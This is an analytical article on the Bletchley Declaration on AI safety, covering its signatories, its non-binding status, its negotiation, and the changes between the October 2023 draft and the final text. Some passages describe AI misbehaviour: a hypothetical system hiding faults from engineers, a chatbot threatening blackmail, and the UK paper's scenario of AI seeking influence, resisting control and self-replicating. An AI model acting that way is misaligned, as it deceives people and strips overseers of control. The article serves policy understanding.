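# The wording of the Bletchley Declaration: how 28 countries and the EU agreed to call AI risk "catastrophic"

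## The summit, the declaration and the terms it uses

The Bletchley Declaration is a joint statement on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) by 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union (EU). The British government published it on 1 November 2023, the first day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Buckinghamshire. In the sentence that drew most attention, the governments wrote that the most capable AI models have potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

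### Why Britain held a summit in 2023

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the summit on 7 June 2023, the day he met President Joe Biden in Washington. The UK government's announcement, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, argued that no country could deal with the technology alone. Officials also made a case for Britain, ranking it third in the world in AI, behind the United States and China, and arguing that leaving the EU let it act faster. Sunak wanted the country to become the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation", a phrase quoted in LBC's *Global representatives gather for Rishi Sunak's AI safety summit*.

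The announcement also mentioned a warning from experts the week before, the Statement on AI Risk, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released on 30 May. Its single sentence begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and lists that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names among the signers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award in computing, and the heads of two leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The organisers wrote in a preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that people found it hard to voice concern about AI's most severe risks. They kept the statement short in the hope of opening the discussion. When British officials summarised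 it a week later, they kept the comparison with pandemics and nuclear weapons but left out "extinction" and wrote instead that AI had the potential "to endanger humanity".

On 4 September the UK government published five objectives for the summit. The first was a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI (roughly, the most capable general-purpose models of the day) and of the need for action. The second was a process for international collaboration that would continue after the meeting, and the third was a view of what safety measures individual organisations should take. The fourth was to find areas for joint research, including new standards and ways to evaluate what models can do. The fifth was to show how safe development would let people use AI for good around the world. The government's official overview, *About the AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), lists them unchanged.

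The summit also produced plans that are not in the declaration. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that on 2 November some of the countries and the companies present agreed on a plan for governments to test new models before release. All the countries attending welcomed plans for a "State of the Science" report led by Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report.

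The UK government first planned for around 100 participants, according to its introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), but about 150 came. The guest list of 31 October, in the government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) guidance on confirmed attendees, includes 27 other governments, 46 academic and civil society bodies, 40 companies and industry bodies, and seven multilateral organisations. Half of the 40 had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). The Chinese attendees listed are the government, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba, Tencent and Concordia AI, which works on AI safety.

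### Who agreed to the text

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), on the UK government's website, ends with a list headed "The countries represented were". The list has 29 entries, made up of 28 countries and the European Union. Six EU members (France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain) are listed individually, and the other 21 are represented only through the Union.

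The Australian Government also counts 28 countries and the EU, but other figures began to circulate at once. Even the UK government's press release, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), is inconsistent. Its main text lists 28 countries "as well as the EU", while its first bullet point includes the EU among the 28. A week later, ministers told Parliament that 28 governments had signed (*Update on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, gives the number as 29 governments. That number is defensible, because a note at the foot of the declaration extends "governments" and "countries" to international organisations acting within their powers. *A.I safety commitment signed by 29 countries, NZ not present at summit* (2023), by New Zealand's public broadcaster RNZ, reports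 29 countries plus the EU, which counts the EU twice.

New Zealand was not represented at the summit and did not sign the declaration. Its officials had expected to go, and the country is on the guest list, but it had only a caretaker government at the time. Three days before the summit, the responsible ministry was still discussing with the British what level of representation would be appropriate, according to RNZ's *New Zealand representatives to join world-first global AI summit* (2023). Chile, by contrast, is missing from the guest list but named in the declaration. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024, bringing the total to 29 countries and the EU, so RNZ's figure, which was wrong when published, is now correct. Judith Collins, the minister responsible, called the declaration "an important international agreement" in the New Zealand Government's *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety*.

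The published text contains no signatures or names of ministers or officials, but journalists and ministers usually call the original 28 countries and the EU the "signatories". Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, spoke of an agreement "signed by attendees".

### A political text

The declaration is a communiqué, a joint statement that officials negotiate before a summit and the attending governments then issue together. A draft existed by 16 October, and the final text came out on the opening day, before most of the summit's discussions. Each government must accept every sentence of such a text, so the wording shows what all of them would agree to, which may be much less than some of them believed.

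Only the declaration is evidence of what the 28 countries and the EU agreed. Papers that the British issued alone, as government or as chair, are evidence of the British view or of what people discussed at the summit. The chair's summary opens as a statement by the United Kingdom, and in it the hosts could report what "participants" had suggested without every country's consent to the wording. One suggestion, which does not appear in the declaration, was that in some circumstances governments should require developers to prove a model safe before deploying it.

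A communiqué like this is normally political and not legally binding. International lawyers generally hold that an agreement between states is legally binding only if the parties intend it to be (*Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements*). The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that codifies international law, is drafting guidance on the subject. Its drafting committee's version, which Fife (2026) presented in June 2026 in *Non-legally binding international agreements*, covers written agreements between states or international organisations that "as such" create no rights or obligations under international law. A statement in the text that it is not binding is normally enough to identify the parties' intention, but the document's label does not decide the matter. Without such a statement, a lawyer has to weigh the available elements together, case by case,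 including the circumstances in which the participants adopted the text and how they behaved afterwards.

The Bletchley Declaration does not state whether it is legally binding, but its wording and structure indicate that it is not. The governments "affirm", "welcome", "recognise", "encourage" and "resolve"; the word "shall" does not occur. The declaration has no ratification procedure, date of entry into force or provision for disputes. *Deciphering the Bletchley Declaration and White House Executive Order*, by the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, describes it as "joint (if non-binding)". Some of the same governments were meanwhile negotiating a treaty on AI at the Council of Europe, and the chair's summary mentions that work as a separate effort.

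The text can still matter legally. Fife explained that the committee chose the words "as such" because a non-binding agreement may have other consequences. Some members pointed out, for example, that such an agreement can count as evidence of how states interpret a treaty.

### Misuse, loss of control and degrees of harm

The signatories trace the "substantial risks" of frontier AI to "potential intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Both phrases come from the specialist debate, where people use the terms with varying precision.

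Misuse is harm that people cause on purpose with the help of AI. An example in the hosts' introduction is a "bad actor" using new AI capabilities to carry out a biological attack or a cyber-attack, or to interfere with a critical system. In these cases the AI may work exactly as its user wishes, and the danger comes from the user's aims.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The declaration does not use the phrase and refers only to "issues of control". The hosts' introduction does use it, but explains only that the danger may come from advanced AI that people would want to be "aligned with our values and intentions", and does not define control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) criticises existing research for often failing to explain what control is, and hence what people would be losing. The 2026 International AI Safety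 Report has a stricter definition, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts. It requires that one or more general-purpose systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, so a system that misbehaves until an engineer switches it off would not qualify.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what people intend it to pursue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a misaligned system as one that tends to act against the intentions of its developers, its users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. Its example is an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, hack and ruin them, which nobody had intended. The declaration refers to "human intent" without specifying whose, and these groups could easily want different things. Misalignment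 is also only one way people could lose control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* argues that AI could cause enough disruption for people to lose control of their affairs, even if no AI system gained control.

The remaining two terms concern the size of the damage. Catastrophic harm is harm on a very large scale, though the declaration sets no threshold in deaths, money or anything else. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. BusinessLIVE's *US, China and scores of governments sign AI safety 'Bletchley Declaration'* (2023) quotes Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, as saying that people call such threats existential "because they could endanger the very existence of humanity".

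The declaration does not use the words "extinction" or "existential", whereas the Statement on AI Risk explicitly names extinction. A government can accept that AI might cause catastrophic harm without accepting that it might end the human species. For example, if terrorists used an AI model to design a pathogen that killed twenty million people, that misuse would be a catastrophe, but humanity would survive and could recover. The harm from loss of control could also vary in scale. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* notes that even if people could never regain control, the result need not be extinction or catastrophe. The outcomes it considers range from dystopian futures to the complete marginalisation of humanity. Some of these would still be existential in the wider sense, because the loss would be permanent.

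### The ten paragraphs

The official text has ten paragraphs, which carry no numbers. In order, their subjects are:

1. The "enormous global opportunities" of AI, and the principle that it should be safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible.
2. The present uses of AI, from housing to justice, and its promise for public services, science and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.
3. Risks in daily life, including bias, privacy and deceptive content.
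4. Frontier AI: what the term covers, misuse and issues of control, and the sentence on catastrophic harm.
5. International cooperation, and a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation.
6. The roles of countries, companies, civil society and academia, and help for developing countries.
7. The "particularly strong responsibility" of those who develop frontier AI for its safety.
8. A two-point agenda: shared evidence about the risks, and risk-based policies in each country.
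9. Support for an international network of research on frontier AI safety.
10. A continuing global dialogue, and a meeting in 2024.

The British government last updated its page for *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) on 13 February 2025, but the declaration's wording is still that of 2023. All ten paragraphs and the list of 29 match a copy dated 1 November 2023 word for word. The current page omits the original heading above the list, "Agreement", and adds a line on New Zealand's joining in October 2024.

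## How the text was negotiated

British officials negotiated the declaration with other governments between early September and late October 2023. No draft is public in full, but Bloomberg obtained one dated 16 October and published excerpts. No known public source records which government asked for which change.

Little about the drafting is on record, so this section distinguishes between documented, reported and inferred claims. A documented claim rests on the final text or on an official record from the time, such as the notice of a vote. A reported claim rests on the word of a journalist or a participant. An inferred claim is worked out by comparing texts or dates. For example, it is documented that the final text contains the word "catastrophic", and reported that Britain pushed for it. The claim that another government resisted it would be a weak inference, because a host can press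 for its own wording without meeting any opposition.

### Preparations, May to September 2023

Sunak traces the summit to a meeting in Downing Street with Hassabis, Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. In *AI's Mythos Moment*, a 2026 interview with Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, on the podcast Tools and Weapons, Sunak recalled the three saying that the speed of progress had surprised them and that political leaders needed to manage the new risks. He said he told his staff the next day to bring governments together. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) dates the meeting to May 2023 and gives the companies a larger role. In its account, the executives discussed how severe the existential risk was and argued that Britain could lead a summit on governing AI.

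Sunak said some British officials doubted that the government could organise such a meeting in six months. On 10 August the government named two people to prepare it, Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford. Akin Gump's *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023), a law firm's note on the appointments, lists what was still undecided that day: the date, the guest list, whether China could take part, and what the summit should produce.

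Black was the experienced diplomat of the two. The Ditchley Foundation's *Jonathan Black*, a short biography, lists posts as deputy national security adviser, senior Brexit negotiator and G7 and G20 "sherpa", the official who prepares a summit for a leader. Clifford came from technology investment. He had co-founded Entrepreneur First, which helps people start companies, and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder of research. According to The Irish Times' *Sunak's AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023), Clifford said on television in June that people could already use AI to create "new recipes for bio weapons" or to launch large cyber-attacks.

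Formal talks began in the week of 4 September, when the UK government published its five objectives and its two lead negotiators, Black and Clifford, started discussions with other countries and some of the leading AI companies. UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a ministerial statement of 19 September, calls the process "iterative and consultative". It also announces that Clifford would become vice-chair of the advisory board of the Frontier AI Taskforce, the government's new unit for evaluating the risks of advanced models, to "unite the Taskforce's work with preparations for the Summit".

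Sunak remembers the negotiators "visiting every single capital, every single company". That is surely an exaggeration, since Clifford worked on the summit for only ten weeks, followed by a two-week handover.

### The October draft

Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*, reported on 19 October that Bloomberg had seen a British draft of the communiqué, dated 16 October and sent to attendees. A separate document gave 25 October as the target for final wording. A person familiar with the matter told the reporters that the text could still change, but that the British were close to a final version.

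Bloomberg quoted four complete sentences and several shorter passages, including the statement on catastrophic harm, a description of risks at the "frontier" of general-purpose AI, the pairing of misuse with "issues of control", and the "particularly strong responsibility" of developers. All of these have counterparts in the published declaration. The main statements on danger were in place by 16 October, though officials later changed individual phrases and dropped a clause about AI systems seeking influence.

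The excerpts are weaker evidence of what the draft lacked. For example, none of them mentions bias or privacy, which are both in the final text. Either officials added those subjects late, or the reporters had no reason to quote them because they were writing about catastrophic harm.

Comparing the 16 October draft with the final text shows only what changed after that date. Talks had already been going on for six weeks, so the draft may have contained wording that other governments had asked for. It would therefore be wrong to assume that the draft was purely the British position or that every later change was a foreign demand.

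There is no second copy of the draft to check Bloomberg's against. The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, published many of the same passages but credited the draft to Bloomberg.

The Council of the European Union, where the governments of the member states meet, provides some independent evidence. Its *Notice of meeting and provisional agenda* (2023), issued on 11 October, lists the summit as an item for a working party on the 17th and adds the letters "NBI". They evidently stand for "non-binding instrument", the heading the Council used for the communiqué later that month. Officials in Brussels had thus classed the text as non-binding five days before the date on the draft.

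### Final wording and approval

The British appear to have met their target. The Austrian parliament's register of EU papers includes the Council of the European Union's *Commission's intention to coordinate the Member States' positions* (2023), dated 25 October, whose full title ends "Final version of the communiqué". The document is marked LIMITE, which restricts its circulation.

A day later, Sunak still spoke of the agreement as not yet secured. In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), delivered on 26 October, he promised to "push hard to agree the first ever international statement" on the risks. Most likely, officials had settled the wording and were waiting for governments to accept it.

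The EU took three days to accept the declaration. On 27 October the member states' permanent representatives in Brussels chose to decide by written vote. In *Written procedure to approve the negotiations and endorse the communiqué* (2023), the Council of the European Union asked each state to answer "YES or NO" by 5 p.m. on 30 October. States could attach statements, but the yes-or-no question left no room for amendments. All delegations voted in favour, according to the Council's *End of written procedure* (2023). The vote gave the declaration the backing of the 21 member states not individually listed in it.

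The published declaration is probably the text of 25 October, or very close to it. If the British had changed the wording after that date, the EU would have endorsed something other than what its members voted for. Confirming that the texts match would require comparing the declaration with the restricted document.

The British published the declaration on 1 November, the summit's first day. According to Henshall (2023), in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and China's vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, shared a stage at the opening session, and their countries signed later that day. The EU, at least, had made its decision two days earlier. Sunak told the summit on 2 November that some people had opposed inviting China and others had said Britain could never get an agreement with it.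 "Both were wrong", he said (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

In the 2026 interview, Sunak described the outcome as "a little bit last-minute.com" and said that a leader never knows until the summit whether it will come together. The EU papers suggest that the declaration was not settled so late. Sunak was speaking of a whole set of agreements, and his remark better fits the one he called most important, an agreement on testing models that some of the countries and companies reached on the second day. A government outside the EU may have held back its consent to the declaration until the end, but nothing on record shows this.

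### What the parties wanted

Britain's aims are the best recorded. According to Milligan and Deutsch, Sunak was pushing for countries to label AI as capable of "catastrophic harm", and Britain wanted a joint position that raised particular concerns about cybersecurity and biotechnology. It also wanted follow-up meetings every six months and an annual "state of the science" report, for which each country would nominate experts.

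The British hosts wanted the summit to address AI's opportunities as well as its risks. Milligan and Deutsch's source expected the opportunities to form a prominent part of the summit. On 22 September, Dowden (2023), in *Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden's speech to the UN General Assembly*, had asked the international community to devote its response "equally to the opportunities and the risks". So the hopeful passages in the declaration were not necessarily concessions that other states extracted from Britain.

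Milligan and Deutsch attribute two aims to the European side. The European Commission, the EU's executive, wanted a process for international collaboration on frontier AI safety. Britain had already published this as the second of its five objectives in September, so its presence in the final text is no evidence of European influence. The EU also wanted any common approach to fit its own AI law, which was still under negotiation and did not pass until March 2024. Milligan and Deutsch also mention an interest in two dangers, the misuse of AI for cyber-attacks and loss of control. If that is right, Britain was not alone in wanting them in the text. According to the title of the Council's document of 25 October, the Commission intended to coordinate the member states' positions. A request from one member state could therefore have reached London as a request from the EU, which would make its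 origin harder to trace even from the correspondence.

Much less is public about the United States. Sunak said President Biden supported the summit early and promised to send the vice-president. He also said he discussed China's invitation with Biden, Secretary of State Antony Blinken and National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan. He did not say what the Americans wanted in the text.

China's participation was in doubt for some time. Some Conservatives, including Sunak's predecessor, Liz Truss, opposed it. According to Ritchie and colleagues, Sunak's team thought an agreement without China would mean far less, but nobody was sure that China would accept an invitation. James Cleverly, then foreign secretary, visited Beijing on 30 August. On 17 September, an editorial in the state-owned China Daily, *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023),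 complained about "anti-China forces" in London politics.

Clifford also went to Beijing, with others from the summit teams. In *Matt Clifford*, a 2024 ChinaTalk interview, he recalled that persuading the Chinese was "much more pushing on an open door" than the British had expected. China was keen for its academics and some of its companies to attend as well. The editorial is consistent with this, since a government indifferent to the summit would be unlikely to object to being left out of part of it. But China did not get the full participation the newspaper wanted. Sunak confirmed in 2026 that Britain held separate sessions for a smaller group of "likeminded countries".

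Clifford was most surprised by how similarly the two sides categorized the risks. Staff of the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute, gave his party a presentation that covered self-replicating AI systems and the danger of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Clifford compared their categories to those on Western online forums about AI risk, and did not know how much the Chinese had borrowed from there. A shared vocabulary would have made it easier to agree on a sentence about misuse and control, though the academy's researchers were not the officials who had to approve the text.

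Wu's remarks at the summit come closest to an official Chinese view. He called AI "uncertain, unexplainable" and lacking in transparency, according to The San Juan Daily Star. Henshall reports that he also defended the open release of AI models and said that all nations had the right to develop and use the technology. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, took the remark about rights as a reference to American export controls. The United States had tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China on 17 October, the day after the date on the draft. The Chinese foreign ministry protested, but China still endorsed the declaration two weeks later.

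Cuéllar attended the summit as a delegate and was president of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute whose staff had helped the British behind the scenes. In *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (2023), he reported that most of the AI safety community saw serious risks in completely open models, while a few people defended openness on principle. Some delegates urged the meeting not to neglect bias, disinformation and lost jobs. Others wanted to ensure that the public in developing as well as richer countries benefited from AI, including through technology transfer.

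The declaration addresses several of these concerns, for example in its passage on help for developing countries. However, Cuéllar does not say which governments raised them, and he describes debates at the summit, when the wording was already final. His account is also imprecise in places. He writes that 28 governments, including China, committed to tests before release, but according to the British chair's summary, only some of the countries present agreed to this.

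### Clifford's "thin" layer and narrow window

Clifford's interview is the fullest first-hand account of what the British were trying to do. He said the summit had two purposes. One was to reach a "truly global" layer of agreement. The organisers had expected from the first day that this layer would be thin, and had said so publicly. The other was to build a layer of agreement among Western countries, which he called "quite thick and getting thicker". The declaration was part of the global layer. Clifford thought it was valuable mainly for starting a dialogue and anchoring some norms in language that China and the United States could both accept.

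Clifford also thought the timing had been lucky. In late 2023, he said, China "felt very behind" in AI, and American export controls seemed to be working. If China had believed it was ahead, it might have seen no reason to take part. By the time of the interview, Chinese confidence had recovered, and Clifford doubted that a summit in May 2024 would have achieved as much, though he added that this was perhaps too pessimistic.

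Clifford had an obvious interest in giving this account. If the organisers always meant the global agreement to be thin, its thinness was not a failure on their part, and if the opportunity was brief, they deserve credit for seizing it. But a negotiator gains little by calling his own agreement "very thin stuff", so that part of the account deserves some trust. Sunak's description of separate sessions for like-minded countries also supports the idea of two layers.

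The claim about China's motives is weaker because it is a British negotiator's impression of how another government felt, and Clifford himself worried about speaking of China as if it had one mind. Drexel had made a similar argument in Henshall's article, which appeared the day after the summit ended. He suggested that Chinese leaders might favour international safety rules if they thought export controls would keep China from matching American progress, because such rules would slow the Americans. He also thought that safety talks might simply give China more time. Sunak instead said that any leader, Chinese or not, would worry about the same risks. All of these motives could have played a part, and no Chinese official has publicly confirmed any of them.

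### Gaps in the record

Sunak's recollections come from 2026, more than two years after the events, and he too has an interest in them. By then he was advising both Microsoft, whose president interviewed him, and Anthropic, whose head was at the meeting he credits with inspiring the summit. *Business appointment application* (2025), by ACOBA, the committee that advised former ministers on outside jobs, records that the Anthropic post is paid. Sunak called it "not obvious" in 2023 that the United States and China would sign the same text, but he did not discuss the wording that made it possible.

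Neither Black, who would know as much as anyone, nor any other government's negotiator is known to have published an account of the drafting. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit summary of pre-summit engagement* covers the views of participants in its consultations before the summit, with a caveat that these should not be read as government policy or as a consensus. It does not report the positions that states took on the communiqué.

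Earlier drafts with the governments' comments would show who asked for what. Without them, the full draft of 16 October would still show which subjects officials added in the nine days before the final version.

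## What the declaration says about catastrophic harm and loss of control

The declaration's fourth paragraph contains nearly everything the signatories agreed about the worst effects of AI. One of its two most important sentences names "intentional misuse" and "issues of control" as sources of risk, and the other contains the words "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Milligan and Deutsch quoted earlier versions of both from the October draft, so readers can see what officials changed after 16 October.

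| Subject | October draft | Final declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the harm | "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Source of the harm | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| Importance of misuse and control | "The most significant of these risks arise from" | "Substantial risks may arise from" |
| What the control problem is | "AI systems may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
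| Narrow AI | "could exhibit dangerous capabilities" | "could exhibit capabilities that cause harm" |
| Systems that need special care from developers | "unusually powerful and potentially dangerous" | "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" |
| What companies should measure and monitor | "potentially dangerous capabilities" | "potentially harmful capabilities" |

Between the two versions, officials changed only two adjectives in the sentence about harm, keeping "There is potential for", "even catastrophic" and "either deliberate or unintentional". They rewrote far more of the sentence about control. They stopped ranking misuse and control above the other risks, added "may" and "unintended", and replaced a description of what AI systems might do with a reference to alignment.

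### The disappearance of "dangerous"

"Dangerous" appears four times in the published excerpts of the draft but not in the final text. In three of those places, officials wrote about harm instead. In the fourth, the sentence about catastrophic harm, they described the capabilities as "significant". They also changed the adjective for the harm in that sentence, probably to avoid using "significant" twice.

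The UK government was using "dangerous" freely at the time. Its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published on 25 September, describes the summit's subject as risks from "the most potentially dangerous capabilities of AI", and the phrase is still in the web version of 31 October. Its discussion paper for the summit, *Frontier AI*, also places narrow AI "with dangerous capabilities" within the event's scope, with models for bioengineering as the example. According to the government's statement as chair, that paper came out on 25 October, the target date for the final wording of the communiqué. Britain had evidently not rejected the word, but another government may have objected to it, or a drafter may have found it too alarming for a joint text.

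Most of these changes affect the tone more than the meaning. "Dangerous" already means that something may do harm, so "potentially dangerous" hedges twice, and "potentially harmful" is, if anything, more direct.

The change in the harm sentence matters more, because replacing "dangerous" with "significant" alters the meaning. The earlier wording, that catastrophic harm might come from a model's most dangerous capabilities, was close to a truism. The final wording is more informative, because a model's most significant capabilities could be the same ones that make it worth building. *Frontier AI* gives an example from the life sciences, where a model that helps scientists plan and troubleshoot laboratory experiments could also help someone make a weapon. The final wording is also vaguer, since nobody can say exactly which capabilities count as significant, but its implication is arguably more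 worrying.

### The harm sentence, phrase by phrase

The governments wrote that "there is potential for" catastrophic harm, but gave no probability or date. A government could accept this wording whether its advisers put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten or one in a million. But the governments stated this potential as a present fact in their own name, rather than attributing the belief to some experts, as the British government did for several risks in its discussion paper. A government convinced that AI could never cause a catastrophe would have had to object or endorse a statement it thought false.

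The word "even" marks catastrophic harm as the extreme case and serious harm as the more ordinary one, but the sentence still commits the governments to the view that there is potential for both. If they had written "serious and perhaps catastrophic", they would have left open whether a catastrophe was possible at all.

The draft's phrase "significant, even catastrophic" matches the top two grades, in order, of the scale in the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023), which rates the impact of emergencies as minor, limited, moderate, significant or catastrophic. "Serious" is not on the scale. The match could be a coincidence, since officials often use "significant" and nothing on record connects the register with the draft. To an ordinary reader, "serious" is probably the stronger word, because a significant harm may just be one large enough to notice.

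The phrase "either deliberate or unintentional" covers three quite different situations:

- Misuse: a terrorist group asks a model for help in making a pathogen. The harm is deliberate.
- Accident: a security team uses a model to write a program that tests a network's defences, and the program spreads and disables a power grid. The model did what the team asked, and nobody wanted the result.
- Misaligned behaviour: a company tells an AI system to keep a service running, and the system hides faults from the engineers because its training rewarded uninterrupted operation. No person intended this, although it might be natural to describe the system as acting on purpose.

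In the last situation, readers might disagree about whether the harm is deliberate, depending on whether they think AI systems can have intentions. The phrase "either deliberate or unintentional" covers both readings, so the governments did not have to settle that question.

The British introduction uses "deliberate or accidental" in a similar place. The declaration's word, "unintentional", was already in the October draft and is broader. An accident is usually a single mishap, but unintentional harm can also build up over years from decisions that nobody regarded as mistakes at the time.

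The word "deliberate" is also broad. In their introduction, the British set out to combat "misuse of models by non-state actors", but the harm sentence is not limited to non-state actors. It would also cover an army that used a frontier model to plan the destruction of a city. However, the declaration does not mention military uses of AI, and the signatories were probably not thinking of their own armed forces.

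Finally, the governments wrote that the harm would stem from the capabilities of "these AI models", meaning frontier AI. They did not mention the companies that build them or the pressures those companies face. *Frontier AI* discusses such causes, including competition that could lead developers to spend too little on safety. By naming only capabilities, the signatories avoided blaming anyone in this sentence, though they assigned developers a "particularly strong responsibility" three paragraphs later.

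The harm sentence does not mention control either. Its "deliberate or unintentional" clearly echoes the control sentence's "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control", and most readers will naturally conclude that a failure of control could be catastrophic. The wording also allows another reading. A government could accept both sentences as written while believing that the only unintentional catastrophes to worry about were accidents like the one with the power grid.

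### The source of the deleted clause

The draft's most striking claim was that AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". *Frontier AI*, a UK government paper, opens its part on loss of control with nearly the same words. It says some experts fear that future advanced systems "will seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control", and that the result could be a catastrophe. The paper came out nine days after the date on the draft, so the clause may have come from an unpublished version of the paper, or the paper may have taken it from the draft, but it was almost certainly British in origin either way.

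The paper attributes the idea to "some experts", calls it contested and adds that many experts think the likelihood very low. It also says that it does not represent government policy. In the October draft, the governments would have asserted the same idea themselves, with "may" as the only qualification. Britain was asking other countries to endorse a claim that its own paper only reported. That would have been reason enough for a cautious ministry to strike out the clause, whatever it thought of the risk.

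According to the paper, an AI system would need both a disposition to actively reduce human control and the ability to succeed against countermeasures. The disposition could come from a malicious person, for example one who gives the system the objective of preserving itself, or from training. Developers cannot write everything they want into code, so they train models to score well on measures derived from data about human preferences, and a model may learn a goal that differs from the intended one. Many goals are easier to reach with more influence and less interference, so a system that consistently pursued an unintended goal might resist control without being instructed to.

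As for ability, the paper found that the models of 2023 showed early signs of skill at manipulating people and attacking computer systems. No system could yet copy itself across networks, adapt and survive on its own, though some could do parts of the task.

The paper also describes a way of losing control in which no AI system seeks anything. People hand over decisions because the systems are cheaper or better at making them. The economy comes to depend on the systems, and taking the decisions back becomes expensive and risky. The paper compares this with climate change, which many people can see is a problem but still find hard to stop. The draft's clause did not cover this kind of loss of control.

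### Weaker or wider

The governments arguably weakened the control sentence. The draft traced "the most significant" risks at the frontier to misuse and control. The final text calls these risks "substantial", which leaves room for others just as large, and says only that they "may arise". It also drops the outcome the draft warned of, a reduction of human control. It refers instead to "issues", which could be anything from a nuisance to a disaster, and the phrase "relating to" leaves the connection vague.

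The final version also no longer describes AI systems as pursuing aims of their own. The draft said that the AI system might "seek", "increase" and "reduce". The final version of the sentence replaces these verbs with the nouns "issues", "control", "alignment" and "intent". Elsewhere in the paragraph, frontier AI systems are still the subject of a verb, where they "may amplify risks such as disinformation".

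Qiu and Cheng (2026), in *Consensus and legitimation in global AI regulations*, found a similar preference for nouns in 47 documents on AI governance. "Protection" and "prevention" were much more frequent than "protect" and "prevent". Qiu and Cheng argue that such nouns make an issue look settled, which helps create surface agreement but leaves the texts ambiguous and so harder to enforce. Their study does not examine the Bletchley sentence on control, and counting words cannot show why negotiators chose them, but the sentence does fit the pattern. A sceptic would find it harder to dispute "issues of control" than "AI systems may seek influence".

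British officials, speaking for themselves, continued to use plainer and more definite language than the signatories had agreed to. In the chair's statement, the UK government listed "loss of control" among the potential harms that participants considered particularly pressing. According to the UK government's text of his speech, Sunak told the summit on 2 November that the analysis of risks had extended to "losing control of AI completely", and that the previous day's statement was about "the nature of all those risks".

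There is also a case that officials improved the sentence. The draft seemed to define issues of control as situations in which AI systems seek influence. That excludes many failures, such as a system misinterpreting an instruction and deleting a hospital's records. The final wording covers such cases because the system has failed to do what people intended. The reference to alignment also identifies a cause, whereas the draft described only one possible result. A research ministry could act on it by funding work on how to make systems do what people intend.

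The declaration's choice of "intent" alone is also more precise than "our values and intentions", the phrase in the British introduction. Clifford used the same phrase in *What does the future of AI look like?*, and the UK government's press release before the summit, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, has "our intentions or values". The glossary of *Frontier AI* defines alignment in terms of both intentions and values.

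Leaving out "values" makes it easier to separate misuse from control. A model that helps a terrorist is aligned with its user's intent, though not with most people's values. If the sentence had included "values", the same event could have counted as both misuse and a failure of alignment. The omission also meant that China, the United States, Saudi Arabia and the other signatories didn't have to consider whose values they meant, though nobody has said publicly that this was the reason for it.

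The word "unintended" further separates loss of control from misuse. If someone deliberately instructs an AI system to escape human control, that counts as misuse under the declaration's wording, even if a loss of control results.

The new sentence is more precise, but it only partly covers the gradual handover of decisions. It applies if the systems people come to depend on are misaligned, but it is hard to point to a failure of alignment if the systems do what they are told and people simply lose the ability to manage without them. Alignment also includes lesser problems. In *Frontier AI*, the UK government noted that discrimination by a biased model "can be seen as a kind of alignment problem". A government could therefore endorse the control sentence with recruitment software in mind, without thinking about machines that escape human control.

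The two readings are compatible because widening the sentence also weakened it. The draft was remarkable for making a specific claim, which was true only if AI systems might seek influence. The final version replaced it with a broader claim that is true if any of many things might go wrong with alignment, and almost everyone already agreed that some of them might.

The draft and the final text both say that the capabilities are "not fully understood", and the final text continues "and are therefore hard to predict". That phrase may be an addition that strengthened the paragraph, or it may have been in the draft too and the reporters left it out of their quotation.

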